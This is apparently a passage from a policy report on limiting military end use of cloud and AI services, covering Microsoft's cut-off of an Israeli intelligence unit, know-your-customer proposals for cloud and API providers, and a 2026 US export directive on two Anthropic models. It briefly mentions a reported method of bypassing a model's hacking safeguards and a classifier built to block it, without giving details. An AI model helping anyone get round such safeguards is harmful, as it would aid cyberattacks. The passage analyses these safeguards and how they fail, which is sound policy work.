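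The strongest practical objection to partial withdrawal is that the customer can move the recordings elsewhere. Up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. The data could also have gone to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them, according to an AP report carried by SecurityWeek.

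Amazon is less free than Microsoft to refuse Israel's business. Along with Google, it won Israel's $1.2 billion Project Nimbus cloud contract in 2021. The contract forbids both companies to suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to leaked documents described in Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials had feared that employees, shareholders or European lawsuits would push the companies to withdraw. The Wire's version of the investigation says the contract specifically rules out the kind of sanction Microsoft imposed. The Intercept had already reported in 2024 that Nimbus runs under "adjusted" terms agreed between Google and Israel, not Google's general ones. If the leaked documents are accurate, Israel already had the guarantees the Israel Democracy Institute was asking for, at least from Google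 and Amazon, although the institute believed Nimbus customers could be cut off too.

Microsoft's decision therefore ended its own part in the project, but not necessarily the project itself. A company may think withdrawing is worth doing for its own sake, but it prevents military end use only if the other suppliers have similar terms and can enforce them. EFF, a digital rights group, praised Microsoft and said that neither Google nor Amazon had substantively answered its questions about their human rights commitments.

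### What changed in 2026

Microsoft later extended its investigation to other Israeli military units and its own staff. In May 2026 it announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, would leave after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators had questioned Haimovich over a claim that the subsidiary had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft temporarily placed the Israeli business under its French one. In its announcement, Microsoft praised Haimovich's results but declined to discuss any of this. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former employees, accused the company of covering up its actions, according to The National (2026).

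Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with a five-page summary and five promised changes:

- stricter human rights review before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic checks on whether its policies still fit a project after the work or the political situation changes;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use and when to report a problem;
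- a new route for reporting concerns, called Trusted Technology Review, which employees can use anonymously.

The item on clearances is central to the case, though the summary does not explain why it is included. An employee with an Israeli clearance may be legally barred from telling a manager in Redmond what a project is for, so the person best placed to check its purpose could be unable to report it. The Decoder points out that the summary omits the staff departures and that nobody examined the data itself.

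Protesters interrupted Nadella's conference speech in May 2025, and in August some got into Smith's office, after which Microsoft fired two employees. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as builders of its technology. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that, a year after the encampment at headquarters, organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military. Cutting all ties would remove the need for a purpose check, because the military could no longer buy anything from Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's help with defending Israeli networks, which few people would call an abuse.

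### Writing a purpose clause that can be enforced

A purpose clause is a contract term that limits what a customer may use a service for. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, the legal scholar Kristina Irion (2026) doubts that such clauses can restrain an army. Irion argues that only limits built into the AI model would be reliable, and wants binding international rules. Irion cites the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or with lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI took the work instead and had to clarify its own safeguards within days. Limits inside a model would not have helped in the Unit 8200 case, because storing audio files requires no model. A contract is a weak tool, but it is one of the few a vendor has for storage, and it could be much better than Microsoft's original one.

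Contracts have to be specific about forbidden uses. In May 2025 Microsoft described its terms as prohibiting use "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, that forbids much of what an army does, so neither side can have read it that way. A ban on "mass surveillance of civilians" is more specific but still open to dispute, since an intelligence officer will say that the targets are potential attackers. Unit 8200's history suggests a clause that could work better. It would forbid storing or analysing the communications of people whom the customer has not individually selected beforehand, with a stated exception for cases such as a hostage search. A separate clause could forbid using the service to choose targets for strikes, a use that a senior Microsoft source says the company had already ruled out in talks with Israeli officials.

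The vendor needs evidence that the customer has agreed in advance to provide. Behavioural detection like that which Anthropic used against distillers depends partly on reading prompts, which a defence ministry will not allow. The ministry might let the vendor compare its storage volumes, locations and AI services in use with what it declared when it signed. If a unit says it is testing cloud security and then fills thousands of terabytes, the vendor has a reason to ask why without opening a file. For the most sensitive projects, both sides could name a cleared inspector who may sample the contents and report only whether they fit the declared purpose. Many intelligence agencies would refuse, but the vendor would then know before signing that it could not verify the purpose, and could decline to host the project.

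The records will miss a lot, so people need a safe way to report misuse. Microsoft's new channel is for employees, but much of the decisive information in 2025 came from intelligence officers. A better channel would accept reports from outsiders too, and send them to investigators who do not answer to the local sales office. The contract should also state that a security clearance does not stop staff from reporting a suspected breach of the terms to a named, cleared person at headquarters.

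The contract should set out suspension in steps. The vendor could first ask for an explanation within a few days and block new uploads to the suspected project, then disable that project, and end the wider contract only if the customer moves the same work to another subscription. The ban has to cover the activity across the whole ministry, or the military could continue it under its other subscriptions. In return, the vendor could promise not to interrupt listed services such as network defence or air-raid alerts, which would ease much of the Israeli fear of a kill switch. Giving notice does let the customer copy its data and leave, as Unit 8200 did. But to prevent that, the vendor would have to withhold an ally's intelligence files, and no government would agree to such a contract.

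Microsoft may soon be able to try such terms. Globes reported in May that the ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Defence units had reportedly already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mostly simple applications such as desktop software. Microsoft will find it easier to insist on a strict purpose clause for those applications, but the clause will also matter less there.

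## Know-your-customer rules for cloud and API providers: the 2024 US proposal and its successors

Microsoft had no US rule to follow when it decided what to ask Israel's defence ministry. The Commerce Department had proposed one in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American companies that rent out servers, storage and other basic computing (infrastructure as a service) verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the concern to foreign customers who train powerful models on American machines.

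Commerce was worried about hacking, and its proposal hardly addresses military end use. But it details what customer information a provider should collect, how thoroughly to verify it, and what to do when the provider can't verify it.

### What a provider would have had to ask

The 2024 proposal would have required each provider to write and follow a "customer identification program". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's full legal name, address, email address, telephone number, the location where they would use the service, and their means of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times. A corporate customer would also have to give its place of incorporation and name its beneficial owners, meaning any individual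 who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control over it.

The provider would then verify these details using documents, other methods, or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. Each provider would have to set out when it would refuse an unverified customer, when it would allow limited use under closer monitoring, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could resolve the problem. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and report to Commerce each year on the foreign customers they had been unable to verify.

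Americans were exempt from verification. A provider only had to use reasonable diligence in checking a customer's claim to be American, so a foreign buyer with a convincing American identity could avoid the rest of the process. Some companies that answered Commerce's first request for comments, in 2021, said the whole scheme would fail because skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks.

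The proposal covers identity thoroughly but ownership only in part, because it counts only individuals as beneficial owners. No individual owns a quarter of a state-owned arms maker, so the provider would record the executives who run it instead. The Singapore subsidiary of a widely held Chinese group might list only its local managers. The proposal also doesn't require providers to ask whether a customer works for an army or what it wants the servers for. Israel's defence ministry would have passed these checks easily, and Microsoft would not have learned about the phone calls from them.

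The proposal would also address what customers do after they gain access, by requiring providers to describe to Commerce how they detect malicious cyber activity. The law firm Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) points out that this goes beyond the usual meaning of customer identification, since the provider has to keep watching what the customer does. However, malicious cyber activity here means breaking into or disrupting computer systems, which a missile designer who rents servers to run simulations does not do.

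### Resellers, training runs and exemptions

Commerce treated American resellers as providers with the same duties. An American company could supply only those foreign resellers that ran their own identification programs, and would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days if asked. If the company knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Commerce excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from its definition of a provider, after several companies argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order.

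An illicit proxy that opens accounts under false names would escape these duties, but each account would still have to pass the identity check, which would raise the proxy's costs.

Providers would also report to Commerce when they knew that a foreign person was using their machines in a way that could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had roughly the same meaning as in export-control rules. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and suggested that they might include the amount of computing used.

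This reporting duty fits a company that rents thousands of chips for months. It would miss most of the military work in the Chinese papers, such as Unit 96941's small model, which the PLA could train on its own machine. It would also miss a distiller that collects answers from an American model and uses them to train its own model at home.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, for itself or for a particular reseller, by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. Commerce would consult the Defense Department, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence community before granting one. It would consider how well the provider spotted warning signs, supervised its resellers and cooperated with law enforcement, and could withdraw the exemption at any time. An exempt provider could replace checks on who its customers were with checks on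 what they did, though it would still have to report training runs. This would be a poor way to screen for military end use, because a defence laboratory's ordinary computing gives few warning signs, while its name is often a clear one.

### Where the proposal stands

The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

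Only part of the 2024 proposal still has a clear legal basis. In a March notice (Federal Register, 2026), the president extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks for another year and named the 2021 order among the measures taken under it. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity rules. According to the same notice, a January 2025 order revoked Biden's AI order. The training reports rested on the revoked order and would need a new basis. The duties on foreign resellers also came mainly from Biden's order, but the 2021 order mentions customers who sublease computing, which may be enough to revive part of them.

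American cloud companies have no general federal duty to identify their foreign customers as the proposal described. Commerce's November 2026 rule on data centres covers a narrower group.

### From rented computing to a finished model

The proposal resembles one that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models. They wanted a threshold that would move as the technology changed, clear duties to keep records and report high-risk customers, and cooperation with other governments. Their main argument was that digital access is easier to control than chips, because a cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while an exporter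 can't recall a chip.

Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt most customers from identity checks. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to identify every foreign account holder, including people on free trials, and would use a technical threshold only to decide which AI training runs they must report.

Neither plan was designed for a customer who sends questions to a finished model. Under Commerce's definition, a customer of rented computing can run software "that is not predefined". A company that rents a server and installs an open-weight model on it fits that description. A company that sends prompts to GPT or Claude does not seem to, because the developer has chosen the software and keeps control of it. Amazon could therefore have had to identify a foreign customer who rented its servers and not the same customer when it only called Claude through Amazon.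 (Whether an API call counts as an export is a separate argument.)

Extending the duty to APIs would change how providers screen customers. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing, so a cloud company has few such customers and can spend days checking each one. A model developer may have millions of customers, many of whom spend a few dollars a month. The amount of use is also a weaker sign of danger for APIs. One prompt about a flaw in widely used software may matter more than a million requests to translate hotel reviews.

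An API developer can read customers' prompts, while a cloud company that rents out machines normally sees little beyond how heavily they are used. An API rule could therefore require less information at the start and rely more on monitoring customers' conduct. Commerce's exemption was based on the same tradeoff, which makes more sense when the provider can see what customers are asking for.

### What AI developers already require

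Developers have begun screening customers without waiting for a rule. CNAS describes identity screening when an account opens as the outer layer of their defences, ahead of monitoring for suspicious behaviour and networks, classifiers that examine prompts, and reviews of past logs. Developers differ in how much identifying information they ask for.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers who wanted its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation had to show a government identity document from a country OpenAI serves, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit is a sensible defence against account farms, because a proxy network would need 20,000 people's documents to verify 20,000 accounts within 90 days, though it could buy or forge them. But the document identifies only a person, not who owns the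 organisation or pays its bills, so an employee of a defence contractor could pass with a genuine passport.

Anthropic reportedly sent its July 2026 document requests to accounts it had already flagged, so an account with normal activity would not have received one. A military buyer doing routine programming would be more likely to face OpenAI's check, which depends on the model requested.

Developers have gone further for the most sensitive model abilities by choosing who can use them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, its model with strong cyber abilities, to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In both cases the developer had to consider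 what applicants wanted to do, which ordinary account checks don't cover.

Vetted access also attracts impostors, and fraudsters had already exploited Anthropic's programmes for security researchers. An applicant that is honest about its identity can also be a problem. A military cyber unit defends its own networks and attacks other people's, and it needs the same ability to find flaws for both. Identity documents will not help whoever has to decide whether to admit that unit.

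### The checks proposed in 2026

The main US proposals of 2026 would require less customer checking than the 2024 rule. They focus mostly on naming offenders and sharing information, and leave developers to check their customers against the names.

CNAS makes the most specific requests. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with industry on voluntary guidance about verifying business customers, mainly to help specialised developers that lack the defences of the biggest companies. CNAS also wants Commerce to put foreign routing services on the Entity List if they have carried distillation traffic and lack adequate know-your-customer controls. Commerce would also tell developers to look more closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, servers, payment channels or traffic patterns with a listed one, because such intermediaries tend to close and reopen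 under other names.

That last check is unusual and useful. It tests whether a new applicant is a past offender, which a recent company registration would not show. It could work equally well for identifying front companies that buy for defence groups. Developers would need good information to do it, so CNAS also wants the National Security Agency to tell them who is behind anonymous accounts.

CNAS proposes going further against named companies, with an emergency order that would let the government forbid Americans to provide AI services to designated foreign parties. Every developer would then have to check whether any of its customers were designated, but CNAS does not propose that developers verify every customer.

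Two bills would support this approach. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April 2026. As CNAS describes it, the bill would have the State Department regularly assess who is extracting American models and publish a list, require the committee that runs the Entity List to decide whether to add those named to it, and authorise sanctions. Providers would have more names to check against but no instructions on how to check. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would give Commerce clear authority over remote use of controlled technology, including through cloud services and model APIs. Commerce could then write licensing rules that force providers to identify their customers, but the bill as CNAS describes it leaves that decision to the department.

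The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, issued on 20 November 2026, deals mainly with how American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash came to use Chinese models, rather than with who uses American ones. Its recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. None of these headings calls for customer verification, though the third and fourth come closest.

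All of these proposals treat distillation as the offence, so a military unit that uses an American model to write software, but does not train a model on the outputs, would not be listed as a distiller. It might appear on another list, but otherwise the developer would have to identify it without help.

### One million customers

Checking every customer produces many mistakes when the people sought are rare. Suppose a developer has one million customers, of whom 500 act for foreign defence programmes, and its check catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 450 military customers and 9,995 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be right, and it would miss the other 50 military customers.

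The numbers are invented, and a 1% error rate would be good for a check that compares names written in several alphabets. For half of the check's flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut that rate to about 0.045%, or roughly one customer in 2,200.

The developer could instead check only customers who buy in high volume or ask for the most capable models. Suppose this group has 20,000 customers, including 300 of the 500 military customers. A check that catches 90% of military customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 270 customers correctly and 197 wrongly, so about 58% of flags would be correct. The developer would miss 230 military customers, including 200 it never checked.

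| Whom the developer checks | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right | Military customers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 customers | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 50 |
| 20,000 high-volume or high-capability customers, 300 of them military | 270 | 197 | 58% | 230 |
| 20,000 such customers, 10 of them military | 9 | 200 | 4% | 491 |
| All customers, with a second check on those flagged | 360 | 500 | 42% | 140 |

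The third row assumes that military customers are no more common among heavy users than anywhere else. About 10 of them are then in the group of 20,000, and the share of correct flags falls back to 4%. A narrower check works better only when the developer has chosen a threshold that military customers are especially likely to cross. Access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a plausible threshold, but Unit 96941 would not have crossed it, because its code summaries needed only an old, cheap model.

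Usage volume is a weaker threshold for customer verification than model capability because customers can split their usage among many accounts, as the distillers did. If a developer limits a capable model to verified customers, each account has to pass the check.

The last row adds a second check for everyone flagged, perhaps a search of procurement notices and published papers. Suppose it correctly confirms 80% of the military customers who reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. The share of flags that are correct then rises to 42%, but the screening misses 90 more military customers. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, because if both rely on the same misread company name, the second will repeat the first one's error.

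Staff time is another reason to check fewer customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify and verify one customer and keep the record. At that rate, checking a million customers would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for some 170 people, while checking 20,000 would take three or four people a year.

Military buyers will also adapt. If they buy through a proxy, the developer sees somebody else's identity, so the 90% catch rate would fall. If the check caught only 30%, the developer would find 150 of the 500 and still flag 9,995 innocent customers, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

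The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the error rate. A developer that closes every flagged account would lose nearly 10,000 honest customers to catch 450 others. Asking flagged customers for a document or a short explanation would instead delay most of them by a day or two. Commerce's proposal allowed for this by letting a provider restrict and monitor an account while it continued its checks.

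### Leaks, missing papers and small providers

Collecting identity documents makes a company a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer-service contractor. An AI developer's records could be more revealing, because they might connect a named person to questions about an illness or a government. Commerce proposed encryption and limits on staff access, but it also wanted two years of records, partly so that law enforcement could access them. A developer can reduce the risk by having a specialist confirm a document and report only the result, though the specialist may then hold a great deal of data.

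Document checks also shut out people without suitable documents. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A Chinese or Iranian exile living legally in Paris may also fail the check if their only passport is from a country the developer does not serve. Commerce's proposal was more lenient than a strict document rule, since it accepted other kinds of evidence and required a plan for customers who could not produce documents. Limiting checks to the most capable models would also help, because people without documents could still use the others.

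The cost to small companies is hard to estimate. Commerce put the total annual cost of its rule between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a wide range because it did not know how many companies resell computing. The low figure assumed about 25 affected providers. The high figure added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce expected that most of them would not be affected. About 99% of those resellers had 500 employees or fewer. Commerce refused to exempt small companies because it thought hackers would use them, a reasonable concern that also applies to military buyers. Letting a small reseller adopt its supplier's identification program, as the proposal did, is a better way to spare it the expense.

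Customers may also leave. Companies told Commerce in 2021 that foreign buyers might move to foreign cloud providers, and AI customers can now also switch to an open model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already choose Chinese open models for their price, performance and adaptability, and identity checks would give them another reason. Toner warned the Senate that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive and draw effort away from other threats, and favoured measures that help against several kinds of misuse at once. Verifying customers of the most capable models can meet that test because it also hinders criminals who want help with hacking, but checking the identity of every user, including students with homework questions, would not.

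Open models also limit what any such rule can achieve. The House committees describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Customer checks by American developers would not have stopped the attacker from using that tool.

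### What banking's record suggests

Supporters of customer checks usually point to banks, which have had to identify their customers for decades. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal borrowed openly from bank rules, which also require customer identification programs and checks on anyone who owns at least 25% of a business customer. Those rules caused difficulties for people without identity documents and for small banks, and raised privacy concerns, but banks kept operating. Most customers now accept that they need an identity document to open an account.

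The record on catching criminals is much less encouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed its members on the reports they file about suspicious customers. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of them. Banks have an interest in showing that the rules waste their time, and a report that nobody follows up may still be useful later. Still, the figure suggests that a system can produce millions of flags that nobody has time to act on. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules intercept less than 0.1% of criminal money worldwide. Estimates of criminal money are rough, and the calculation leaves out crimes that the rules deterred.

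Banks have also failed to do the checks they promised. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to breaking US anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For years it had left most of its transactions unmonitored while holding down compliance spending, and one group of launderers had bribed its staff with gift cards. An AI developer faces the same temptation, because its largest customers bring in the most money and cost the most to investigate. A rule that only requires a written programme would not remove that temptation. Outside auditors who test whether the checks work, for example by trying to open accounts under false names, would give a developer more reason to maintain them.

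The comparison with banks is also imperfect. American banks all have the same duty to check customers, so a customer turned away by one can't easily find another that won't check. AI developers each set their own rules, so a military buyer can choose the one with the most relaxed rules. A shared legal minimum would fix that among American companies. Banks can also report suspicions to a government office set up to receive them, and the law protects them when they do, whereas AI developers are still asking the US government what they may tell one another. And a bank can often trace money to the next account, but a developer can't trace an answer once the customer copies it.

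## The June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's 2024 know-your-customer proposal never took effect, but on Friday 12 June 2026 the department imposed a much stricter requirement on a single AI developer. At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

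Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

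Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a bank in Frankfurt and a Canadian student in Boston. It also applied to the company's foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted.

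### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is plausible, because a developer may hold a customer's email address, payment card and log-in locations, none of which shows citizenship. Judging by location would misclassify an American in Paris or an Indian engineer in Seattle. Business customers are even harder to check, because the developer contracts with the company and may never learn which employees write the prompts.

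Anthropic would have had to check every user's status to identify the foreigners, including Americans, whom Commerce's 2024 proposal had exempted from verification. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone with access, since the model was three days old. BIS estimated in 2024 that verification would take 20 minutes per customer. At that rate, checking 100 million people would take about 33 million hours, or a year's work for some 17,000 employees. Automated document checks would be much faster, but no company could set them up in one Friday evening.

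Anthropic's explanation is weaker for Mythos, whose users were a limited set of organisations that Anthropic had picked. The company could also identify its own foreign staff, because American employers must check every recruit's right to work. With a few days' notice, it could probably have kept Mythos running for American staff at American partners, but it could not have screened Fable's users in time.

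### SK Telecom and the partner list

The administration had already objected to one Mythos partner. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which relays a Washington Post report, the government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had admitted about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to supply the new names, and the administration began reviewing export controls during the delay.

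One of the new partners was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House asked Anthropic to cut it off, and Anthropic did so at once, before anyone threatened export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, but officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The group also owned a stake in the state carrier China Unicom until 2009, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denied any connections to China.

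An ownership check would have cleared SK Telecom, because its parent is Korean. Beijing can threaten a company's investments in China, but those investments don't give it the power to issue orders. It is reasonable to consider this leverage before handing over a tool that finds weaknesses in networks. But it is weak evidence of military use, and none of these reports mentions any work by SK Telecom for the PLA.

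### The exemption and the restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June and held talks with the government almost daily. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

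With this exemption, Commerce began screening employers instead of individuals. A French engineer at an American utility could now use Mythos, but only if the utility was approved. Screening employers is much easier to administer and closer to how Anthropic already sells to businesses.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models in his announcement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Mythos remained limited to selected partners, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign organisations could have it.

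The government got a new classifier that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. Both measures address what any user can make the model do, and neither distinguishes foreigners from Americans.

### A military-intelligence rule applied worldwide

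Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that particular exports now need a licence. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers that might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter was unusual because it named no buyer and covered every foreigner.

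The directive rested on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used it before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, section 744.22, is the rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and it lets BIS demand a licence when it sees too high a risk of diversion. Lutnick mentioned that risk but gave no facts to support it.

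Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. But its lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

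There is a sensible argument for going beyond the named countries. Anthropic already refuses customers in China, so a licence requirement for China alone would have changed little on paper. The companies that distilled Claude reached it through proxies and false accounts, which a military buyer could also use. But a rule against foreigners does not stop such a buyer from posing as American instead of, say, Singaporean.

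### Whether using a model is an export

Section 744.22 requires a licence for exports, but BIS had held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown noted on 30 June that the industry still relied on all three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considers what Commerce might be controlling. A model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights would apply only to foreign staff who handle them. Commerce might instead control particular answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer containing a working cyberattack might qualify. Commerce might also claim that any use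 of the running model is an export, but this is the hardest claim to defend.

Commerce made that last claim, and the Harvard Law Review essay finds it strained. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release of it. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the compiled form of a program. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic's case, especially because distillation copies only some of a model's abilities.

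Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and, on 15 June, called its legal framework plausible at first sight. Bloomberg had not yet published the letter, so Rozenshtein could only guess which provisions Commerce had cited.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to Commerce's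 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments.

### The Remote Access Security Act and Legion's lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute by giving Commerce clear authority over remote use. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day. A companion bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators had gone to the same committee in December 2025. Neither bill appears to have moved since.

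*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, says that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the authority it used in June. Legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt, so the bill alone is weak evidence, but BIS's own opinions also suggest that Commerce lacked this authority. Even if the bill passes, Commerce would still have to decide which models are controlled items and which users need a licence.

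The courts have not settled the question of remote access either. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's arguments that the order went beyond the 2018 act and that no export classification covers a cloud-hosted model. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

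Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Judges usually dismiss challenges to orders that no longer exist unless the government is likely to repeat them. Legion could cite Kessler's warning at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers bypass the government's voluntary review before release. But a general threat to developers may not show that Legion itself will lose access again.

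### Technology control plans for a lab's own staff

The order's treatment of Anthropic's foreign employees was self-defeating. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a CSET estimate cited in Just Security's article on vetting.

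Just Security's alternative to exclusion is the technology control plan, which defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The employer identifies the controlled material, decides which jobs require it, and keeps everyone else away from it. Most foreign employees can then do their work without a licence.

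Just Security proposes three levels of vetting.

| What the employee can reach | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and restricted-party lists |
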